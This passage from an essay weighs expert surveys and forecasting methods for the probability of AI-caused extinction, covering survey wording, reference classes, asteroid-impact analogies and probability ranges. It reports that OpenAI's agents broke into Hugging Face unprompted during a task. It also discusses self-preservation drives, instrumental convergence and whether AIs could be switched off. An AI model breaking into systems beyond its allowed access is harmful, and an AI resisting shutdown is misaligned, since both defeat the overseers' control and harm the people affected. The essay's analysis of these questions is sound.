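| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
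| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

At least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements in the top two rows, since 77 and 43 add up to 120. (Field's abstract gives 78 per cent for the first.) A respondent could consistently agree with both, just as an aircraft engineer can think that newspapers exaggerate the danger of flying and that her profession should worry about crashes. The 77 per cent is therefore good evidence that most of these experts don't regard AI catastrophe as fantasy, but it doesn't show how likely they think it is.

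The safety researchers' views are close to everyone else's on whether advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself. They differ much more on whether people could simply switch it off and whether today's methods lead to AGI. If a larger sample showed the same pattern, experts would mainly disagree about how soon powerful AI will arrive and whether humans could stop it, rather than what it would aim for. But this sample is tiny. It probably included only seven safety researchers, judging by their averages, which are all multiples of one-seventh. Most of them came through a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

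Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain technical terms, including *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying in operation, whatever their main goal is. Hinton's warning about subgoals and Bostrom's paper-clip story both rely on this idea. Yet 63 per cent of respondents, and 70 per cent of the academics, had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. Field overstates this unfamiliarity in his abstract, where he writes that only 21 per cent had heard of the term. In the body of the paper, 21 per cent is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

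The people who knew the safety terms least were also the least concerned. The better people knew instrumental convergence, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only -0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in their answers. The difference looks larger for *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors). Among people who knew that term well or fairly well, 15 per cent thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But only about 25 people knew the term that well, so the 15 per cent is about four people. The 25 presumably included the seven safety researchers, whose average rating is so low that none of them can have agreed. Without them, the figure would be four in 18, or 22 per cent, which is still below 41 per cent.

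The most concerned respondents, however, knew slightly less about the concepts engineers use to build AI systems. These differences in vocabulary are small, and vocabulary is an imperfect test of understanding. They are therefore weak evidence for a sceptic who concludes that worried people know less about how AI works, or for a safety researcher who thinks calm goes with ignorance of how it might fail. About half the respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is most of what "instrumental convergence" means, but only 37 per cent knew even a little about the term. Similarly, 43 per cent had at most heard of *empirical risk minimisation*, a textbook term for what many of them do when they train a model.

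### Which came first

Field suspects that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with alignment research rather than from disagreement with it. In that case, reading more of it would make engineers worry more. But the worry may come before the reading, because people who fear that AI will kill everyone have more reason to find out what scalable oversight is than people who think the idea is nonsense.

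This selection can be strong. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something comparable was about 50 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent.

Even if reading about alignment does make people worry, that wouldn't show that the worry is justified. Most people who write about alignment think it matters, so newcomers mainly read one side. People who can define a trine (an angle of 120 degrees between two planets) are probably more likely than others to believe in astrology, just as people who can define herd immunity are probably more likely to trust vaccines, but only the trust in vaccines is well founded.

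Field's survey included a small experiment that bears on this. He assigned each respondent at random to one of four short readings:

- an essay by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, on why alignment is hard;
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning that is mostly about other technologies;
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher;
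- a *Wired* article about AI that mentions neither AGI nor extinction, for comparison.

Respondents rated the nine statements again afterwards. They had become slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and which text they had read made little difference. They found Russell's text the most convincing.

Field takes this as a sign that experts' views are hard to change. That may be right, but only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each text, so only a large effect would have been detectable. Five minutes of reading also teaches far less than years of study, so the result is weak evidence against the idea that knowledge produces worry.

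A better experiment would admit applicants to an oversubscribed AI safety course by lottery, and ask all of them to estimate the risk of extinction before the course, after it and a year later. Because chance decided who took the course, earlier worry could not explain a difference between the two groups. But the applicants would all already be interested in the subject, so it would be better still to pay a random sample of machine-learning engineers to study for several weeks. Some would read the best case for the risk, some the best case against it, and some both. If each one-sided group simply moved towards what it had read, that would suggest persuasion. If the people who read both sides, and could explain both accurately, consistently became more worried, that would be evidence that knowledge produces worry. If they became calmer, that would support the sceptics.

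### A median of 10 per cent

Katja Grace has led four much larger surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 people, and 2,778 answered. The team asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent.

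The team carried out the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial press, gives the details. Of 19,874 people invited, 2,052 replied, or about 10 per cent, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the same question doubled to 10 per cent, while the mean rose only to 18.3. Across all versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25. A quarter gave 1 per cent or less, according to the figures in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* Typical opinion in the field is therefore far from both Yudkowsky's figure and LeCun's.

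Worried people may be more willing to answer such a survey. In the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the research group that runs the series, Grace replies that her 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that about 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. She also found the same median, 5 per cent, among people who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans.

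This is a good answer to the charge that campaigners had inflated the result, because people who have barely considered a danger are unlikely to be campaigning about it. But it also makes the survey less authoritative. In the survey, "very little" thought meant "I can't remember thinking about this", so a probability from someone who chose that option is a first impression, even if she is very good at machine learning. The result also does not fit well with Field's. In a sample 25 times as large as his, people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median probability as researchers in general. The match may be partly an accident, though, because people like to answer in round numbers such as 5.

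The wording of a question can change the answers a lot. In the 2024 survey, Grace's team asked some researchers when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the answer was 2042. When the team asked about the automation of every occupation instead, the answer was 2098. Yet a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. If the answers to two such similar questions are 56 years apart, neither date deserves much trust. Answers about extinction varied less. In 2023 the median answer was either 5 or 10 per cent for every version of the question, including one limited to the next hundred years.

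Survey results also depend on how the bad outcome is defined. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A bad hurricane can cost $100 billion, so the result is less alarming than it may seem next to Grace's.

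Some researchers object to how Grace asked about extinction. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich says her questions assume that AI will eventually be able to do every task, which not all researchers accept. Tim van Erven, of the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Marcus asks for the same explanation, which a percentage alone doesn't provide. Grace agrees that the forecasts are probably unreliable, but she argues that the survey disproves the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and her figures are good enough to support that more limited conclusion.

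### Three per cent in *Nature*

A much lower figure became popular in the spring of 2026. On 21 April, *Nature* published an article by Elizabeth Gibney on whether warnings of AI doom are realistic, which reported that about 3 per cent of AI researchers name existential risk as their main worry. The technology site Intelligibberish repeated the figure in *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), but the headline leaves out the word "main". The 3 per cent doesn't include researchers who worry about existential risk but worry more about something else.

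The figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a University College London study by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026). In the summer of 2024 they wrote to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online. One open-ended question asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories. One of the researchers acknowledges in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the sorting involved subjective judgement.

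Existential risk came to 3.4 per cent, but no worry was common. The most frequent, malicious use, reached 10.6 per cent. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 per cent) separately, although both are close to what Grace's respondents were estimating. The three total 8.4 per cent, nearly as much as misinformation at 8.8 per cent. The true share may be a little lower, because the team could put one answer in up to three categories.

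A person's main worry also doesn't show how likely she thinks other dangers are. A man who believes there is a 10 per cent chance that his house will flood in the next fifty years may still worry most about the boiler, because it breaks down every winter. Grace's respondents gave a median estimate of 10 per cent for extinction or something comparable. Yet Portfolio reports that 83 per cent of them saw the spread of false information by AI as a substantial or extreme concern, and only 46 per cent said this of powerful AI with badly set goals. So the two surveys are compatible.

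Still, a flood would only damage the house. It would be strange for a researcher who really believed there was a one in ten chance of everyone dying or losing power for good to worry more about deepfakes. She may think the danger is distant or that she can do nothing about it, or she may have had no figure in mind until someone asked for one. The 3 per cent is a reason to doubt how firmly researchers hold the 10 per cent estimate, though it does not refute it. Neither figure represents the whole field. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 people they analysed were about 4.3 per cent of those invited.

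About half of the London team's respondents thought AGI was inevitable. Of these, 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who disagreed. Like Field's table, this suggests that many unworried researchers doubt AI will become powerful enough to be dangerous, and may not believe that a powerful AI would be safe.

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. The idea comes from the sociology of technology, and they think their results support it. But asking people what worries them most does not measure how certain they are. The survey also provides little evidence about the people closest to the most powerful models, because three quarters of the respondents worked in universities, and those who worked for companies could have been at any firm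 that uses AI.

### Testimony from the laboratories

Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in Grace's surveys as well, because their employers publish less than they used to. But on 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 of them made their views public in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that they included senior executives. The signatories asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Willison (2026) soon counted 1,324 names, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

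The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the break-in was the first security breach Altman had felt "viscerally". He later said that companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

The signatories are well placed to judge how fast AI is advancing, because people who work on unreleased models can see evidence that academics cannot. They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, according to the text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Automating AI research is the first step of the extinction argument, but the letter is much weaker evidence about extinction itself. The signatories wanted the means to slow down in case it became necessary, and someone with a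 p(doom) of 1 per cent could reasonably want that as much as someone with a p(doom) of 50 per cent. The share of staff who agree is also unknown, because nobody knows how many read the letter and declined to sign. And signing took less courage at OpenAI and Anthropic than it might have, because both companies endorsed the letter.

Other insiders do give probabilities. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked there and at OpenAI, at about 50 per cent. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative, with safety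 teams over-represented. An anonymous survey of a random sample of the companies' staff would be better evidence than the interviews and the letter combined.

### When to defer

Hanania, an American political writer, argues that outsiders can generally trust experts who agree, but that AI researchers cannot agree on anything. He is right that nobody can simply adopt the experts' view when they don't share one. But agreement isn't enough, because the experts' judgement must also have been tested. Passengers have good reason to trust a pilot who tells them the plane can land in the wind, because she has landed hundreds of times and would have found out by now if her judgement was poor. AI researchers haven't been able to test their judgement about superintelligence this way, because none of them has seen one arrive.

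A layperson can separate the questions specialists can test from those they can't. Engineers find out every few months whether they correctly predicted what the next models could do, and safety researchers can test whether a model pursues goals nobody intended. On questions like these, an outsider should usually defer to specialists where they agree, and give their views more weight than her own hunch where they disagree. Nobody gets that kind of feedback on whether humanity could stop a superintelligence, so she has to treat a researcher's probability estimate as an informed opinion at best and ask for the reasons behind it.

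A reader shouldn't choose an expert because his answer suits her. To adopt LeCun's figure, she needs a reason to think that the half of Grace's respondents who gave 10 per cent or more are badly wrong, and to adopt Yudkowsky's, she needs a reason to reject nearly all of the respondents' answers. Such reasons may exist, but they have to come from the arguments, because LeCun and Yudkowsky have each spent decades on the subject and can't both be right. Averaging everybody's answers doesn't solve the problem either, because it gives a guess from someone who has never considered the question the same weight as an estimate from someone who has studied it for years.

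Still, the surveys give her a reason not to dismiss the danger without considering it. If the extinction argument depended on an elementary mistake about how AI works, the people who build AI would be well placed to notice it. About half of those who answered in 2024 thought there was at least a one in ten chance of extinction or something comparable, so the argument probably doesn't depend on such a mistake. It could still be wrong about something they know less well, such as how hard it would be to kill everyone.

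## Giving a probability to something that has never happened

A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent, rather than 1 or 40, should be able to explain where the figure came from. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody can. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they imagine announcing that aliens have an 80 per cent chance of landing on Earth in the next ten years. Anyone would ask for their evidence, but they complain that people forget to ask when the number is about AI.

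They don't object in principle to giving probabilities for one-off events. But they argue that a forecaster can defend a number to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction by AI. The first is induction, which means counting how often something happened in similar past cases, as car insurers do. The second is deduction from a theory of how the thing works. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can be this precise because he has worked out that the man is hunting for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. The third is subjective probability, where a forecaster with neither past cases nor a theory can only weigh up what she knows and name a figure.

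### How astronomers do it

Astronomers know roughly how often a ten-kilometre asteroid hits the Earth, even though nobody has ever watched it happen. Narayanan and Kapoor use this as their example of a sound estimate for an extreme event.

Asteroids collide and break up, and the fragments collide in turn. Boslough (2024), in *The threat from cosmic flotsam*, explains that these collisions leave far more small asteroids than large ones, in a pattern called a power law. Each tenfold increase in size makes an asteroid rarer by the same factor. The intervals below are from Boslough, except for the 140-metre figure, which is from Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, and the one-kilometre figure, which is from *NEOWISE Observations of Near-Earth Objects* (2011).

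| Object | Average time between impacts |
| --- | --- |
| A few metres across | a few months |
| 20 metres (Chelyabinsk, Russia, 2013) | 50 years |
| About ten times the energy of Chelyabinsk (Tunguska, Russia, 1908) | 500 years |
| Over 140 metres | 11,000 years |
| Over 1 kilometre | 700,000 years |
| 10 kilometres (the one that killed the dinosaurs) | 100 million years |

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the method as extrapolation from thousands of small impacts to large ones. But extrapolation alone can go badly wrong. Tunguska had about ten times the energy of Chelyabinsk, and impacts like it are about ten times as rare. An asteroid ten kilometres across is 500 times as wide as the Chelyabinsk one, so at the same speed and density it would carry about 125 million times the energy. If impacts kept getting rarer in proportion to their energy, one that size would happen every six billion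 years, which is longer than the Earth has existed. The real interval is about sixty times shorter. Tunguska's energy is uncertain, and a small error in estimating how quickly impacts become rarer with energy grows into a huge one when extrapolated that far.

Astronomers do better because they can count the large asteroids while these are still in space. Nugent and colleagues, whose calculation was a semester project for six undergraduates, worked out the rate for objects over 140 metres like this:

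1. Surveys had found 10,502 such objects by mid-2023. Three earlier studies suggested on average that this was 46 per cent of the total, so about 22,800 exist.
2. The students used a model of the whole population to generate five million imaginary asteroids with realistic orbits.
3. They computed each asteroid's path for 150 years. Three hit the Earth, which is a chance of about four in a billion per asteroid per year.
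4. Multiplying by 22,800 gives 0.009 per cent a year, or one impact every 11,000 years.

The estimate rests on only three hits, and one more or fewer would have changed it to 0.012 or 0.006 per cent. But it agrees fairly well with other estimates. Nugent and colleagues list estimates going back to 1941, and all but one are within about a factor of ten of each other. Astronomers can also check such models against small impacts. For ten-metre objects, *NEOMOD 2* (2023) predicts an impact about every 17 years, while satellite records of exploding fireballs suggest one about every 10 years, with an uncertainty of a factor of two.

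Asteroid impacts are the best case for this kind of estimate, but even here researchers can estimate how often they happen much better than how many people they would kill. The first full risk assessment, in 1994, put the threshold for a global catastrophe at an asteroid between half a kilometre and three kilometres across, and simply assumed that any larger impact would kill a quarter of humanity. Researchers have to infer the effects on climate from volcanoes, nuclear tests and traces of ancient impacts. Boslough reports that recent simulations suggest the threshold may be lower than scientists had thought.

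### What is missing for AI

AI has no equivalent of the asteroid survey, because nobody can examine a superintelligence before someone builds it. We also know of no pattern, such as a power law, that would let us estimate the risk of losing control over the whole world from the number of smaller incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. The asteroid population changes so slowly that last century's impact rate still applies to this century, whereas AI models change every few months.

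Some researchers have tried to build theories anyway, estimating when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain and then assuming how much the brain uses. Narayanan and Kapoor object that these assumptions are far less certain than those in the asteroid model, and that they concern only when such a system might arrive, not whether people would lose control of it.

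Other models do cover loss of control, by splitting the route to catastrophe into stages and giving each a probability. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* does this, but acknowledges that its inputs are subjective and that experts commonly disagree about them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides p(doom) into four component probabilities and finds illustrative values that reproduce the figures of well-known people, including LeCun's. As far as its authors knew, nobody had yet asked experts for the four components. A model like this can show which beliefs would lead to LeCun's figure, and it may expose a contradiction between someone's beliefs, but it cannot show that the beliefs are right, because the arithmetic adds no evidence about AI.

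### Which past cases resemble AI

Without an adequate theory, a forecaster might estimate the probability from past cases, but the result depends on which cases they choose. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives two examples in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). Someone can argue that none of the hundred major inventions since agriculture has killed humanity, so the rate is about zero. Someone else can reply that an intelligent species has given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times, and the newcomer wiped out its predecessor every time, so the rate is about 100 per cent. Readers of LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis".

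If each of a hundred inventions had carried a 3 per cent risk of causing human extinction, humanity would still have survived them all about one time in twenty, so a record of zero extinctions doesn't mean the risk is zero. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace adds one imaginary extinction and one imaginary survival to the record, which puts the risk at 1 in 102, or about 1 per cent. The figure of a hundred is arbitrary. If only weapons able to destroy cities count, almost no inventions remain.

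The species figure depends even more on which species are included. Fossils rarely show why a species died out, and some of those ancestors may have evolved into their successors rather than been displaced by them. Among all the animal species that humans have encountered, the extinction rate is far below 100 per cent; rats, for example, have survived centuries of attempts to exterminate them.

Sceptics often use a third reference class, failed predictions of doom. Every past prediction of human extinction has failed, but no one could have survived to record a success. The same problem applies to the Spectator columnist's remark that the world still turns. The class also describes forecasters rather than technologies, so it can justify ignoring a prophet who offers no reasons but is little help in judging an argument that a reader can examine. Warnings of smaller disasters are more useful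 here, because some came true and left survivors who could record them.

If AI disasters are more like industrial accidents, the probability of extinction is tiny. Chemical plants and mines have killed thousands of people at a time but never come close to killing everyone, so any estimate for extinction has to extrapolate far beyond the record. The blogger titotal tries this in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, using the unusually good data on terrorism. The deaths from more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years follow a power law across three orders of magnitude. Extending the line by another seven, to the whole human race, gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next fifty years. titotal advises against taking this seriously, because a slight downward curve in the line would make the answer a thousand times smaller, and the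 slope itself changed a lot during the fifty years. There are also no attacks at the far end of the line to check it against, whereas astronomers can count large asteroids. A further problem with using accidents as a guide to AI is that a gas leak has no goal and doesn't change its behaviour when people try to stop it.

The four classes give probabilities ranging from a few in a billion to near certainty. Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they conclude that none of them helps, on the grounds that none concerns whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. A forecaster can at least ask whether what caused the outcome in the old cases is present in the new one. Humans displaced other species because they wanted land and food and were better at getting them, so that class is relevant to the extent that AI systems pursue their own ends and compete with people for resources.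 If AI systems only do what their users ask, the record of inventions is the better guide. The unprompted attack on Hugging Face is slight evidence that AI systems don't only do what users ask, but it doesn't establish that they pursue their own ends, since the agents were still working on a task that people had given them.

She should also be suspicious of a class if someone chose it after seeing what its members have in common, or if adding or removing a few cases drastically changes the estimate. Both the dozen species and the hundred inventions do badly on these tests.

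*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1 per cent of humanity within a decade, which implies an annual chance of about 2 per cent. It finds that events killing 10 per cent were about a tenth as common. People have invented many technologies, and by its count none caused a catastrophe on that scale. So newness alone is no reason to expect a technology to cause a disaster. Someone who predicts one has to point to a property that earlier technologies lacked. One candidate is AI's predicted ability to outthink its makers and act on its own goals.

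### Inside and outside views

Forecasters take the outside view when they estimate from past cases, and the inside view when they estimate from the details of the case at hand. A couple taking the inside view of a new kitchen might list the jobs, add up the days and decide that it will take five weeks. If they ask their neighbours, they may learn that kitchens on their street took three months. Usually they should believe the neighbours, because a list of jobs leaves out the things nobody thought of. But if they are only replacing the cupboard doors, the neighbours' experience will mislead them.

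The extinction argument, which runs from automated research to misaligned goals to loss of control, is an inside view, while "The world has always survived new technology" is an outside view. Taking the outside view also requires judgment, though people sometimes treat it as the humble and scientific choice. Someone has to pick the reference class, and the pick depends on what she thinks AI is like. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, complained in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people were using the term for so many methods that it did more harm than good. He wanted them to name the method they had used instead. This would help, because readers can more easily question "I looked at a dozen species" than "I took the outside view."

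*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* considers it close to impossible to merge the inside and outside views in any deep way. A shallow way is to use the inside view to decide how much weight each reference class gets. Suppose someone thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that advanced AI will be like other inventions, with a 1 per cent risk of extinction, and a 5 per cent chance that it will be like a more capable species, with a 50 per cent risk. Her overall figure is about 3.5 per cent. If she raises the weight on the species class to 20 per cent, the figure rises to about 11 per cent. If she instead keeps the original weights but cuts the risk from inventions to 0.1 per cent, it falls only to about 2.6 per cent.

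These inputs are made up, but they show where most of the disagreement is. Whether past inventions suggest a risk of 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent hardly matters to someone who thinks AI might turn out to be more than an invention. She and the sceptic disagree about how likely that is, and counting past inventions won't settle it.

### Judgement without a method

That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found speculation that anyone might produce. One idea was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

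The wording of the question can matter more than anything people know about the subject. titotal reports that the tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, and their median estimate for extinction by AI was 2 per cent. In a follow-up, the organisers gave examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked people to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median answer fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. titotal blames anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number comes to mind first. People asked for a percentage think of numbers between 1 and 100, but after reading about lightning they think of very long odds. At least one of the two medians must be wildly wrong, and neither wording is obviously neutral. People who have thought hard about AI might well be less swayed by wording than these graduates, but Grace's researchers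 also answered in percentages, and many of them had hardly considered the question.

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox find no single best method but recommend wider use of the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise. They also complain that people who study existential risk still quote badly made estimates when sounder ones are available. The Delphi technique can stop experts from simply copying the most famous member of the panel, but it can't supply evidence that nobody has.

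### Ignorance does not favour safety

Many people hear that the numbers have no basis and conclude that there is nothing to worry about. Alexander calls inferring safety from complete uncertainty the "safe uncertainty fallacy." He was criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody foresaw what the printing press would do, that extinction by AI is a distant possibility like every other imaginable future, and that society should go ahead with AI. Alexander gives the example of astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would find it reassuring that we had no idea what was going to happen.

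Alexander then considers two versions of Cowen's argument and finds a problem with each. The first is that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible futures, so its chance would be 1 per cent. But by that method, anyone could lower the estimated risk from the starship just by thinking of more things the aliens might want, such as to hand out gingerbread. The second is that a danger nobody has proved should count as zero. Alexander replies that early in 2020, doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied whether it did.

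Cowen makes a better point, which Alexander quotes but doesn't answer. He argues that it is easier to imagine how things could collapse than how they might stay stable, so people become gloomier the longer they argue about the future. That is a good reason to discount a vivid scenario, but we can't tell from it how much to discount, and it certainly doesn't reduce the risk to zero.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and give a probability that is too high. titotal imagines asking a friend called Ed for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next fifty years. Ed knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99 per cent sure that it won't, so he says 5 per cent. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes Ed's answer about 700 times too high. Someone who says 5 or 10 per cent for AI only because a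 lower number would sound overconfident is making the same mistake.

Alexander comes close to this himself when he writes that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a probability of 50 per cent. His own reply about the gingerbread shows that the figure depends on how the possibilities are divided. Ignorance gives a 50 per cent chance that AI kills everyone if the possibilities are that it does or doesn't, but 33 per cent if they are that it kills everyone, some people or nobody. In a later essay, *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he says that nobody is this ignorant, because everyone knows that most technologies don't destroy the world and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. He's right, but that knowledge is compatible with a wide range of probabilities. Alexander's own estimate was 33 per cent in the first essay and 20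 per cent by 2100 in the second, and he shows no calculation for either.

### What a number adds

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who refuse to use numbers still make forecasts, but in vaguer words. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk, and that governments should choose policies that suit a range of estimates. Hickman asks how much the restrictions would increase the risk and what range of estimates the policies should suit.

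The second question is fair. The first is less damaging, because people can know whether something raises or lowers a risk without knowing how large the risk is. A driver can be sure that worn tyres make a crash more likely without knowing how likely she is to crash. But Narayanan and Kapoor would still need reasons for thinking that restrictions raise the risk, and like everyone else, they have no past cases to base those reasons on.

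Numbers don't guarantee that people understand one another, either. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that this is about a thousand times too high for the label. Still, nobody would have noticed the misunderstanding if she had only said "optimistic" without giving a figure. Their remark also implies a limit for optimism of roughly 0.015 per cent, which seems inconsistent with their view that such numbers are meaningless.

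Hickman's best argument is that numbers let us follow how opinions change. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34 per cent on 15 December, 45 per cent on 28 January and 70 per cent on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. This is impressive, but the forecasters had many past invasions to learn from, satellite images of the troops and an answer within weeks, and people forecasting extinction by AI have none of these.

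She also gives an example of how numbers might help two people who disagree about AI. One puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at one in a million and the other at 10 per cent. Then hackers use AI to shut down the American power grid for a day. The first person had thought such an attack only 1 per cent likely, so she is shocked and raises her estimate to one in a thousand. The second had thought it 80 per cent likely and moves only to 10.2 per cent.

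The sceptic's numbers in this example are inconsistent. If she thinks the attack has a 1 per cent chance, seeing it happen can raise her estimate of catastrophe at most a hundredfold, even if catastrophe never happens without such an attack. Her estimate could therefore rise from one in a million to at most one in ten thousand. If an attack would really persuade her that the risk is one in a thousand, her estimate today should be at least one in a hundred thousand. The mistake helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have shown her that her beliefs were inconsistent if she had said only that the risk was "negligible" and would become "a concern".

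### Acting without a figure

People who refuse to name a probability still have to decide how to act. A government that lets companies train ever more powerful models is acting as though the risk were low enough to accept, whether or not any minister has estimated it.

In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani denies that decisions need probabilities. He proposes that people suggest courses of action, criticise and improve them repeatedly, and then choose the one that best survives criticism. Good committees do work this way. But when someone objects that a proposal might kill everyone, the others have to decide whether that is likely enough to take seriously. To do that, they need some view of how likely it is, even if they don't express it as a percentage.

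This shows less than people who like numbers sometimes suggest. A man who leaves his umbrella at home evidently thinks rain is not very likely, but nobody could tell from this whether he would say 2 per cent or 25. An action reveals only whether someone's estimate is above or below some threshold, and the person may not have a precise estimate at all.

### Ranges

A range is therefore often more honest than a single number. Someone might say that the risk of extinction by AI this century is between 0.1 and 20 per cent, and that she sees no good way to narrow it down. She would be rejecting both near certainty of doom and near certainty of safety, without claiming to know more than she does.

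Alexander thinks giving a range is unnecessary. The chance of heads is 50 per cent both for a coin known to be fair and for one biased in an unknown direction. He says a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind it can ask. He is right about a single bet. But suppose one coin is fair and another has either two heads or two tails, with equal chances. A gambler who sees the second coin land once knows how it will always land, while she learns nothing from seeing the fair coin land. She should be willing to pay to see one toss of the second coin before she bets on it, even though she would have put the chance of heads at 50 per cent for both. A range conveys this sort of information. If p(doom) could be anywhere from 0.1 to 20 per cent, research that narrows it down may be worth a lot.

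An average can hide a wide range of estimates. Suppose two equally believable models put the risk at 0.1 and 10 per cent. Their ordinary average is about 5 per cent, but their geometric mean, which multiplies the two figures and takes the square root, is 1 per cent. If each model really has an even chance of being right, 5 per cent is the correct figure for a single bet. Forecasters who combine many people's opinions often prefer something closer to the geometric mean, because it gives one very high estimate less influence. The discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk* defends both kinds of average and warns that relying on a summary figure alone is dangerous.

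The ends of a range are judgements too, so a forecaster who can't defend 5 per cent may not be able to defend 0.1 or 20 either, and anyone can avoid criticism by saying "between 0 and 100". She therefore needs to explain what would have to be true for the risk to lie outside her range. In the example above, she could say that she would go below 0.1 per cent only if she were convinced that people could always switch off a dangerous system, and above 20 only if she thought that today's training methods would almost inevitably produce hostile goals.

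### Whether anybody responds

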